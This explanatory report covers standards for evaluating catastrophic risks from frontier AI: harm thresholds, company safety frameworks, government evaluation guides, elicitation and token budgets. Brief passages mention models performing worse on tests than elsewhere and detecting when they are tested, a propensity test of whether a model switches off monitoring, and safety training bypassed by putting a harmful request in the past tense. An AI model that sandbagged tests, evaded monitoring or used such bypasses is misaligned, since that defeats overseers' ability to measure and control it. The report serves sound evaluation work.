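# Standards for Evaluating Catastrophic Risks from AI, and the Role of National Safety Institutes

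## What is a catastrophic-risk evaluation, and what is a standard for one?

A catastrophic-risk evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model, or a product built on one, could contribute to very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests, mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back.

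A technical standard is a documented, agreed specification of how to do or measure something. For example, makers of medical devices follow an international standard for managing risk. Evaluators of frontier AI have no standard this settled. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge".

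### What counts as catastrophic

*California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the state's law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Others have since copied this definition. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion reflects the idea that what matters is marginal risk, the danger a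 model adds to what people could do without it.

The cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so the definition would, oddly, seem to exclude a billion-dollar cyberattack by a gang that closely supervised the model carrying it out.

The thresholds for catastrophic harm have also changed over time and differ between documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two states, puts New York's original threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a note from another law firm, reports that New York later replaced this with California's wording. OpenAI uses two thresholds at once. Its main internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands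 of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The dollar figures in the two documents differ more than a hundredfold, and nothing in the science of testing favours one over the other. No test yields a count of deaths, because testers measure abilities and someone then has to argue from the ability to the harm.

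The three kinds of danger that recur in these documents are chemical and biological weapons (often grouped with nuclear and radiological ones), cyberattack, and loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts that grew out of an intergovernmental summit, defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. The report judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that models did not yet have the abilities it would take.

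### One model, from threat to release

Suppose a company has finished training a model, and its staff worry that it could help someone make biological weapons. They begin with a threat model, a description of who could cause the harm, what steps they would take, and where AI would make a difference. The staff settle on a small group with some university training in biology and little laboratory experience. Such a group would meet many obstacles, and the staff judge that the model would help most when an experiment fails and the group cannot tell why.

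That choice affects the test, since they would have needed a different one if they had pictured a trained specialist in a hurry. Researchers still dispute whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills. A standard could require evaluators to write down the threat model, show it to outside experts, or cover a fixed list of threats.

Next the staff define the ability they want to measure as diagnosing faults in laboratory procedures, and choose a set of 200 questions to test it. They then have to show that skill at these questions amounts to the ability they care about. This is called construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. They also check whether the questions were public, since a model may have been trained on them, and whether the questions are so easy that every recent model scores near the top. A standard could require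 each of these checks.

Testers must also decide how to run the test. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score badly on a test of what it knows, so testers adjust prompts, supply tools or train the model further until it shows what it can do. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and when it is done poorly, the model's low score is falsely reassuring. Suppose the model answers 140 of the 200 questions correctly and human specialists average 120. A standard could govern how such a result is produced and reported, including the number of attempts, the settings, the choice of specialists and the contents of the written report.

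The score alone does not establish the risk. The company compares it with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has promised stronger protection, but 140 correct answers do not show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. The company can run a slower and more expensive experiment with people, or it can assume the worse case and strengthen its safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers chose the second option in 2025, releasing new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

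Our imaginary company does the same. It then has to test the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and decide whether to deploy the model. California's law leaves this choice to the company, but a large developer must publish how it reviews its assessments when making that decision, and must publish summaries of the assessment results no later than the model's release.

A few days before the first AI safety summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) had already set out much the same sequence: assess the risk, fix thresholds in advance, tie protective measures to each threshold, assess the remaining risk, and be ready to pause. The government offered these steps to companies as options and expressly declined to mandate any of them.

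### Kinds of evaluation

The question set in the example is an automated benchmark, one of several kinds of test. The fullest recent list of these kinds is in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of governments' AI institutes.

- In an automated benchmark, evaluators put a fixed set of questions or tasks to a model and have software, often another language model, score the answers.
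- For an agent task, they give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets over many steps.
- A safeguard test, one form of "red-teaming", is a deliberate attempt to get past a model's protections.
- In an expert assessment, specialists judge whether the model performs a specialised task at a professional level.
- An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with the model and without it, for example with only an internet search.
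- Propensity tests concern how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do. Evaluators might check whether it switches off monitoring when it has the chance.

Different dangers need different tests. Loss of control would require a model that has the ability to escape oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity, so a test of ability alone covers only one of these three conditions. For biological weapons, the main uncertainty is usually whether a real person would get further with the model's help, and an uplift study comes closest to measuring that.

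The Network's guide covers only automated benchmarks. It says new evaluators will probably start with these because they are relatively easy to repeat across many models. It also warns that once evaluators decide to automate the scoring, they tend to choose tasks that a machine can score.

### Four things called "standards"

People who argue about AI safety standards may have quite different documents in mind.

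A consensus standard comes from a formal body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees negotiate the text. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. ISO and its sister body for electrical technology have published standards for managing AI risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the committees wrote these largely for narrow AI (systems with one purpose) and before frontier models appeared. The paper adds that current safety practice at the frontier sometimes departs from established risk management, or even undermines it.

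Government guidelines are quicker to produce. An agency drafts the text, invites comments and publishes the result. NIST gave the public 60 days to comment on its draft guide to automated benchmarks, and adoption is voluntary. The Network's guide is also a government guideline, although several governments back it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates the guide to 24 July.

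Codes attached to a law have more force than their voluntary status suggests. Companies need not sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and more than two dozen had signed by December 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires providers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must repeat the assessment and mitigation until each risk is acceptable.

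In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for and respond to severe risks. The frameworks have similar outlines but differ on the points that matter most to an evaluator, such as where the thresholds lie and how often the company tests. A company can rewrite its own framework, but in California a large developer must now follow the one it has published and publicly justify any material change within 30 days.

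The four overlap. California's law requires large developers to explain how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but that provision names none, and hardly any exist for frontier evaluation. OpenAI (2026) presented its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an account of how its practices fit California's law and the European code, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

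### Checking the work, and deciding what is acceptable

Conformity assessment means checking that someone has followed a standard. The developer can check itself and issue a declaration, a customer can check a supplier, or an independent body can inspect the work and certify it. In AI the nearest common term is "audit", which Bengio and colleagues use for formal reviews of a model's performance and impacts, of an organisation's compliance with standards and policies, or of both. All of this depends on requirements that an outsider can verify. For example, an inspector can check whether a company reported the number of attempts per question, but has almost no way to check whether it followed an instruction to "use suitable prompts".

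A certificate of that sort would show that the company ran its tests properly, but not that the model was safe to release. Breath tests for drivers are roughly similar, in that one specification covers the accuracy of the device and a separate law sets the limit. Engineers can largely settle the specification, but the limit depends on how much danger a society will accept and for what benefit, and countries with equally good devices choose different limits.

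Risk managers make the same distinction but use the word "evaluation" differently. In the vocabulary that Ziosi and colleagues take from ISO, "risk analysis" means working out how likely and how severe a harm is, and "risk evaluation" means judging whether that level of risk is acceptable. An AI "evaluation" in the ordinary sense of a test is therefore part of risk analysis.

Most attention so far has gone to measuring risk, but deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder. Some companies define what they will tolerate in terms of marginal risk, the danger a new model adds beyond existing models and other technology. This approach is reasonable but limited, because each risky release by a competitor raises the baseline and makes the next model's added risk look smaller. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision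 that a risk was acceptable.

### Where the safety institutes came from

Governments had little capacity to test frontier models themselves until late 2023. That November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States announced their AI Safety Institutes. Japan soon followed. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study by the think tank IAPS, describes these three institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Testing was central to their work, alongside research, standards and cooperation with industry and other governments. Early critics warned that the institutes might duplicate the work of existing standards bodies or lose their impartiality through closeness to the companies.

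At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Governments there also agreed to link their institutes, and the Network launched that November. By mid-2026, 11 jurisdictions had a safety institute or a similar body, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The British and American institutes had both changed their names by then.

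### The evaluation gap

The Bletchley summit also led to the series of reports that Bengio chairs. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call the main difficulty facing all these bodies the "evaluation gap", which is the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and what it does, or enables, in the world. They trace it to three causes.

Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to. With multiple-choice questions, for example, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Tests can also understate a model's ability. In experiments, models have performed worse on tests than in other settings, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

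Even a sound benchmark score may predict little about how a model behaves in use. In one experiment that the report describes, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Careful testing would not have exposed the problem, because the benchmarks measured other things.

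The remaining cause is that testers cannot foresee every way a model might fail or every use people will find for it. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. For chemical and biological weapons, the report could not determine whether current evaluations understate or overstate the danger, partly because testers usually examine one tool at a time but a real attacker might combine several.

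## How should a standard connect a feared harm to a test result?

A test score can justify holding back a model only after a series of judgements. Someone has to describe the threat, identify the step at which AI would make a difference, choose a measurable proxy for that step, set a threshold, allow for error, and decide in advance what the developer must do when a model reaches the threshold. If a standard omits any of these judgements, the developer makes it instead, possibly after seeing the result.

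### From the threat to the duty

A standard should start with a threat model. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, calls this a "threat profile" and recommends that developers list these profiles before training a model. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently. But Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

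The next link, the step where AI matters, needs its own place because help with some steps of an attack raises the overall chance of success much more than help with others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small group must complete four steps to carry out an attack, with an 80% chance of success at planning, 50% at getting materials, 5% at the laboratory work and 5% at using the product. If the steps are independent (real ones are not quite), the group's overall chance is 0.1%. A model that made the planning flawless would raise that only to 0.125%, while one that raised the laboratory step from 5% to 15% would triple it to 0.3%. Yet planning is much easier to test, because it is mostly text. A developer that skipped this link could put its safeguards in the wrong place after an alarming score on planning, or miss more important help with other steps after a low one.

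Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they measure a substitute, such as work with a harmless organism. This again raises the problem of construct validity. NIST wants developers to document how the substitute relates to the real danger, including the uncertainties.

The threshold has to be set before the test. Otherwise staff decide what counts as worrying after seeing the result, perhaps with a launch already scheduled.

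NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the real one, because attackers have more time than testers and keep learning after release. It suggests a larger margin where the harm is more severe or less certain. The margin is hard to quantify. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold margin, measured in the scale of training. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

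As a simpler kind of margin, a standard could treat a threshold as crossed unless the evidence rules it out. OpenAI faced this kind of doubt in the summer of 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in its model Astra. By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold. Under such a rule, developers with weak tests would have to adopt expensive safeguards, which would at least give them a reason to improve the tests.

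The last link is the duty, meaning what a developer must do when a model reaches the threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not yet say what those safeguards would be. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the whole framework by August 2026, with Astra already close to the threshold. (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models.) Until the duty is settled, outsiders know that something will happen at the threshold, but not what.

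### What NIST asked of developers

NIST's draft, NIST AI 800-1, covers every link except the threshold. It has seven objectives: identify the misuse risk, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, mitigate it, monitor for misuse, and disclose what the developer did. For each objective, NIST lists practices, recommendations, and the documents that would show whether a developer had followed them. The draft is voluntary and covers deliberate misuse but not accidents, so it excludes much of what people mean by loss of control.

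Some of NIST's requests are more demanding than they look. It asks developers to compare their past risk predictions with what similar models later did in the world, which is the only way to find out whether the predictions are accurate. It also asks them to account for any gap between how hard their testers tried to draw out a model's abilities and how hard an attacker could try.

The second draft added an appendix on evaluation methods. NIST sorts tests by their setting (from written questions to a physical laboratory), by how testers grade them, by whether the model works alone or helps a person, and by whether the result says something absolute or only ranks one model against another. It also sorts them by how closely the task resembles the misuse:

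- The task may be nearly the same as the misuse, as in an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system.
- It may be a safe stand-in that calls for the same abilities.
- It may be one step of the misuse.
- It may merely draw on similar skills.
- It may be something that experts are confident is easier than the misuse.

Much of the appendix's value comes from what testers can learn when a model fails. If a model fails at an easier task, or at one necessary step, that is good evidence that it could not manage the whole task. If it succeeds, they learn much less. This is why NIST suggests starting with quick automated tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to slower, more precise tests when the results are inconclusive or point to a risk. As models improve and pass the easy tests, testers can no longer use those tests to show that the ability is missing.

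NIST's draft sets no level of risk or ability at which a developer must act. It refers developers to their own "organizational risk tolerances". Two companies could therefore follow every practice in the draft, get identical test results, and make opposite decisions about release.

NIST seems never to have finalized the document. It published the first draft in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts, and invited further comments until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The timeline in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology rules, ends with the close of that consultation, and no final version has come to light since.

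### Compared with what?

One of NIST's changes to the second draft was to give more weight to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. The argument for this is that withholding a model that adds no risk deprives its users of its benefits without protecting anyone.

But each release raises the baseline, so small marginal risks add up. Suppose each new model makes a group's chance of success a tenth higher than it was with the previous model. After a dozen releases, the 0.1% in the example above would be just over 0.3%, even though no single release added a large marginal risk.

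A baseline with a fixed date prevents this but has other problems. As the date recedes, it becomes harder to find people who still work as people did then, because ordinary search engines now include AI. And once one model has crossed a fixed threshold, its successors will probably cross it too, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. A standard probably needs both a fixed baseline, to decide when safeguards become compulsory, and a current one, to judge how much risk a particular release adds.

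### One danger, three companies

The three best-known developers all set thresholds for biological weapons in their safety frameworks, which are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in force since July 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

| Company and level | Ability that crosses it | Baseline | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
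| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | No date | Keep up its "ASL-3" protections: filters on use, access controls, security |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces scarce world-leading experts for a well-funded team developing a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response |
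| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Tools of 2021 | Strong misuse safeguards before outside release; strong security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without people | None given for this level | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
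| Google DeepMind, tracked | Helps actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant but not severe harm | No generative AI | Internal sign-off on remaining risk before outside release |
| Google DeepMind, critical | Helps the same actors, adding expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | The same, plus a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and a recommended security level |

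Suppose testers find that a model helps science graduates make a known toxin that could kill a few hundred people. OpenAI's High level, read literally, would apply because it covers known threats and sets no minimum number of deaths, so the company would need strong safeguards in place before release. At Google DeepMind, the result would probably reach only the tracked level, which would require an assessment but not a safety case. Anthropic could argue that the toxin lacks the potential for catastrophe and that neither of its thresholds applies.

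The companies' standards differ more at their highest thresholds. If a model enabled one expert to design a dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI would have to halt development. Anthropic would first ask whether the model could replace the few hundred or so people worldwide with the relevant skill. If it could, Anthropic would expand its protections and continue development. Anthropic says it can pause whenever it sees fit, but it is not required to. Google DeepMind's levels concern actors with low to medium resources, so a model that helped a well-funded team of experts might not cross any of them.

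When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others raced ahead. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic still promises some measures regardless of competitors, including the ASL-3 protections.

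Other companies' thresholds differ in how skilled they assume the person being helped is. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the wording of twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Microsoft rates meaningful help with a known weapon as High if it goes to someone with a science education, and as Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. The Emirati company G42 sets its threshold at help for someone with only introductory experience of biology. Nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development.

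None of the three frameworks in the table ties a biology threshold to a test score. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level, but publishes no figures for them. It may also move an alert threshold that a model has already reached if it judges that the real danger is still distant. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them.

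### How outsiders graded the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria covering how each company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the process. They supported each of the 780 judgements with a quotation and a reason. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

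All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many of their thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The best-practice score was 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers tolerances and thresholds. This is probably because companies can copy audit committees and risk officers from other industries but have no existing biology threshold to copy.

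The percentages depend heavily on the grading criteria. The graders worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and adapted their criteria from a scheme that some of them had helped to write, which was modelled on aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. A company that doubts whether those industries are the right model will lose marks. The graders also assessed what the documents promise rather than what the companies do, and acknowledged that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published new versions since. The finding about missing tolerances is more reliable than the ranking, because any reader can check it against the texts.

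### A sum with two unknowns

Suppose 200 groups a year attempt an attack, each with the 0.1% chance of success worked out earlier. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2 a year. If a model triples each group's chance to 0.3%, the expected number rises to 0.6 a year, and the chance of at least one success in a year rises from about 18% to about 45%.

Measuring such small chances directly is impractical. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 0.1% success rate from a 0.3% one at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 7,800 people in each group. So testers measure a step where success is more common and infer the overall chance from that.

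Suppose testers establish that the model multiplies the chance of success by between two and four. With 200 attempts a year and a starting chance of 0.1%, the model then adds between 0.2 and 0.6 expected successes a year, a threefold range. But the number of attempts is a guess. If the model triples the chance of success, it adds 0.04 expected successes a year with 20 attempts and 4 with 2,000. If the starting chance could also be ten times lower or higher, the addition ranges from 0.004 to 40. Better testing would narrow only the threefold range, because the ten-thousandfold range comes from uncertainty about the number of attempts and the starting chance.

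The test is still useful because the tripling holds no matter how many groups try, but it cannot establish whether the result is tolerable.

### Thresholds for risk or for ability

Some want developers to state their limits as probabilities of harm. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but leaves outsiders nothing to examine. A stated figure also lets outsiders see when a company loosens its limit. Developers also need a tolerance to decide how good their safeguards must be. If filters stop nine in ten of the extra successes in the example, the model adds 0.04 successes a year instead of 0.4, but a capability threshold can't be used to decide whether 0.04 is acceptable.

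Defenders of capability thresholds can point to the calculation above, in which a company that wants to release its model can choose inputs from the low end of each range and report a tiny, seemingly precise risk. Nuclear engineers based their estimates on long records of how pumps and valves fail. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted attacks, and attackers can adapt when defences improve. Testers can check a model's abilities before release without estimating the number of terrorists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says safety frameworks must prepare for risks "that have not yet emerged", in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote. Microsoft, in wording that METR reproduces, defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding is still developing.

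The reply is that setting a threshold still requires the guess. Putting it at "significantly helps a science graduate" rather than at a lower level of help assumes something about how many graduates might try and how much damage they could do. The same ability is also more dangerous in a product with a billion users than in one with a thousand. Google DeepMind partly concedes the point by defining its critical level in terms of "expected harm", which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, although it gives neither.

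Flexibility is the weaker of the two arguments for capability thresholds, because it mostly benefits the company that is being flexible. The argument from ignorance is a strong reason not to use probabilities to decide each release, but a much weaker reason not to use them once to set the threshold. A standard could have a public body state how much risk it will tolerate from each threat. Experts would work back from that tolerance to a capability threshold and a margin, using wide ranges for their inputs and publishing them. Testers would then report only on capability. The scheme that Stelling and colleagues apply has a similar structure. It pairs each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguards, and an explicit risk tolerance justifies the pair. This approach would not make the guesses any better than they are now, but it would let people outside the company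 see and dispute them.

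## How must an automated test be run for its result to count?

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can complete 65% of a set of hacking tasks, and an evaluator reports that a new model completes 60%. The model could still be capable of reaching 65%, depending on how the evaluator ran the test. Some choices that are rarely stated with the main score, such as how long the model may work on each task, can change the score by far more than five points.

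The two government guides to automated benchmarks cover these choices. NIST published the first, AI 800-2, as a draft in January 2026. The Network of governments' AI institutes built on it in its July 2026 guide for third-party evaluators, organisations that are neither a model's developer nor its customer. The Network's guide cited AI 800-2 as a draft, and NIST does not appear to have finalised it since.

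### Deciding what to measure

The Network asks evaluators to write down the purpose of a test before they build or run it, because the purpose affects every later choice. Comparing two models may require identical conditions for both, while finding out the most harm a model could do requires its best performance, which may mean treating each model differently.

Next, evaluators define the ability they want to measure, which the Network calls the "measurement construct". "Finding and exploiting a flaw in a web application without human help" is a workable definition, whereas "hacking" is too vague. The evaluators must also state what the definition leaves out, such as attacks on people's passwords. They should measure each skill separately where they can, because otherwise a model that finds the flaw but cannot exploit it would get the same zero as a model that can do neither.

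The Network also recommends preregistration, a practice from other sciences in which researchers agree on their experiments before they collect data. For AI tests, this means someone reviews and approves the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before the evaluators start working on the model.

Testers choose a benchmark only after that. The Network assumes they will use an existing one and wants them to read its questions where possible. They should check for leaked or overly easy questions and make sure the questions are varied and numerous enough. A human baseline also helps, since a score of 10% could be excellent on a test where specialists score 12%.

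Good baselines are hard to get. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) rates its hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need. By May 2026 it had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two strongest models AISI had tested were already solving almost all of those, so the suite could barely measure how capable those models were.

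### Drawing out the ability

Besides improving prompts and adding tools, testers can elicit better performance by having the model generate several answers and choose the best, or by having copies of the model criticise one another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

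How hard testers should try to elicit a model's capabilities depends on the threat. AISI notes that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing power. Good prompts could reasonably be enough for a test meant to represent a petty criminal, but not a state.

This makes models harder to compare, because a prompt that suits one may handicap another. The Network therefore says that evaluators should always mark every model's answers the same way, but may vary the prompts and settings when they want to find out what each model can do.

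Having adjusted the prompts, testers must not report the score from the questions they used for adjusting them. The Network calls this one of the most common and damaging mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the benchmark into three sets with no questions in common:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings;
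- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which testers do not look at until the tuning is over and use only for the final score.

Reporting only the best of many attempts tends to inflate the score, because the best attempt is usually a lucky one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, and a tester tries 20 equally good prompts. The scores will typically vary by chance by about five points either side of 60%, and the best of the 20 will average about 69%. A tester who reported that figure would put the model over a 65% threshold by luck. The same prompt would score about 60% on new tasks.

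In a test for dangerous abilities, this mistake errs on the side of caution, but it spoils comparisons. A model tested with 20 prompts will look more dangerous than an equally capable one tested with two. A developer hoping for a low score could also do the opposite and keep only the lowest-scoring prompt. This is one reason the Network wants a record of every setting that testers tried and discarded. AISI also has its researchers report the techniques that failed.

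The percentages are a rule of thumb. The tuning set only needs enough questions to tune on, so evaluators with a very large benchmark can keep more of it for the final score.

### How long the model may work

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On a long task, a model uses tokens to plan, run tools, read the results and try again. Testers usually cap the number of tokens to control costs. Until recently the cap made little difference, because models got stuck early and made no progress with the tokens they had left.

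This changed in late 2025, at least for hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute and Irregular, a security company, ran with unusually large token budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took twice as many tokens as the one before. An average attempt with the 50-million cap still cost only about $10, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000.

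AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. In May the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation, but the direction of the effect isn't in doubt.

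AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long one takes millions. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to matter most for catastrophic risk. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

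Larger compute budgets don't help on every benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budget on five public benchmarks well beyond what evaluators usually allow and averaged the gains over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
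| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little with larger budgets, partly because the usual budgets were already large. Medicine is the real exception, because the models stopped improving there well within a small budget. All ten models McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

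That explanation fits another of McFadyen and colleagues' results. They let models submit answers repeatedly, sometimes telling them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Which figure is more relevant depends on the threat. A hacker sees at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone following a model's advice in a laboratory might wait weeks to find out. Even the 9-point gain overstates what a real user would get, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was right, and a real user would not know which one to trust.

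Reasoning effort is a separate setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. According to the Network, higher effort usually raises both scores and cost, especially in fields such as advanced mathematics. Evaluators should report the setting they used. McFadyen and colleagues kept effort high throughout, so their figures show the effect of the total budget but not of effort.

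AISI still uses a cap of only 2.5 million tokens to track progress in hacking over time. It explains that a fixed cap makes old and new models comparable, and that without it the newest models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon. But the cap affects how fast models appear to improve, as well as how capable they appear. For models released in the year before AISI's later analysis, progress looks about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

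Irregular has proposed choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. Choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success makes sense if the threat model assumes an attacker who wants to limit spending, but it could badly understate what a wealthy attacker would achieve.

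AISI and McFadyen et al. both want evaluators to report a curve of scores against budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. This seems right, and it means a threshold of 65% is incomplete without a budget. Otherwise the developer in the example could score above or below the threshold by choosing how long to let the model work.

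### Other settings, and what counts as success

Several less visible settings also affect the score. The Network tells evaluators to record which company hosted the model, because the same model can perform differently on different services, some of which run a cheaper but less capable compressed version. Evaluators can check for this by comparing a few results with the developer's published scores. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on.

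A model's answers vary from one run to the next, and some variation remains even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The Network therefore recommends running each question several times. Evaluators then have to decide how to combine the results. If a model succeeds at a task in 20% of runs, its average score on that task is 20%. It has a 67% chance of solving the task if one success in five runs is enough, and a 6% chance if at least three are required.

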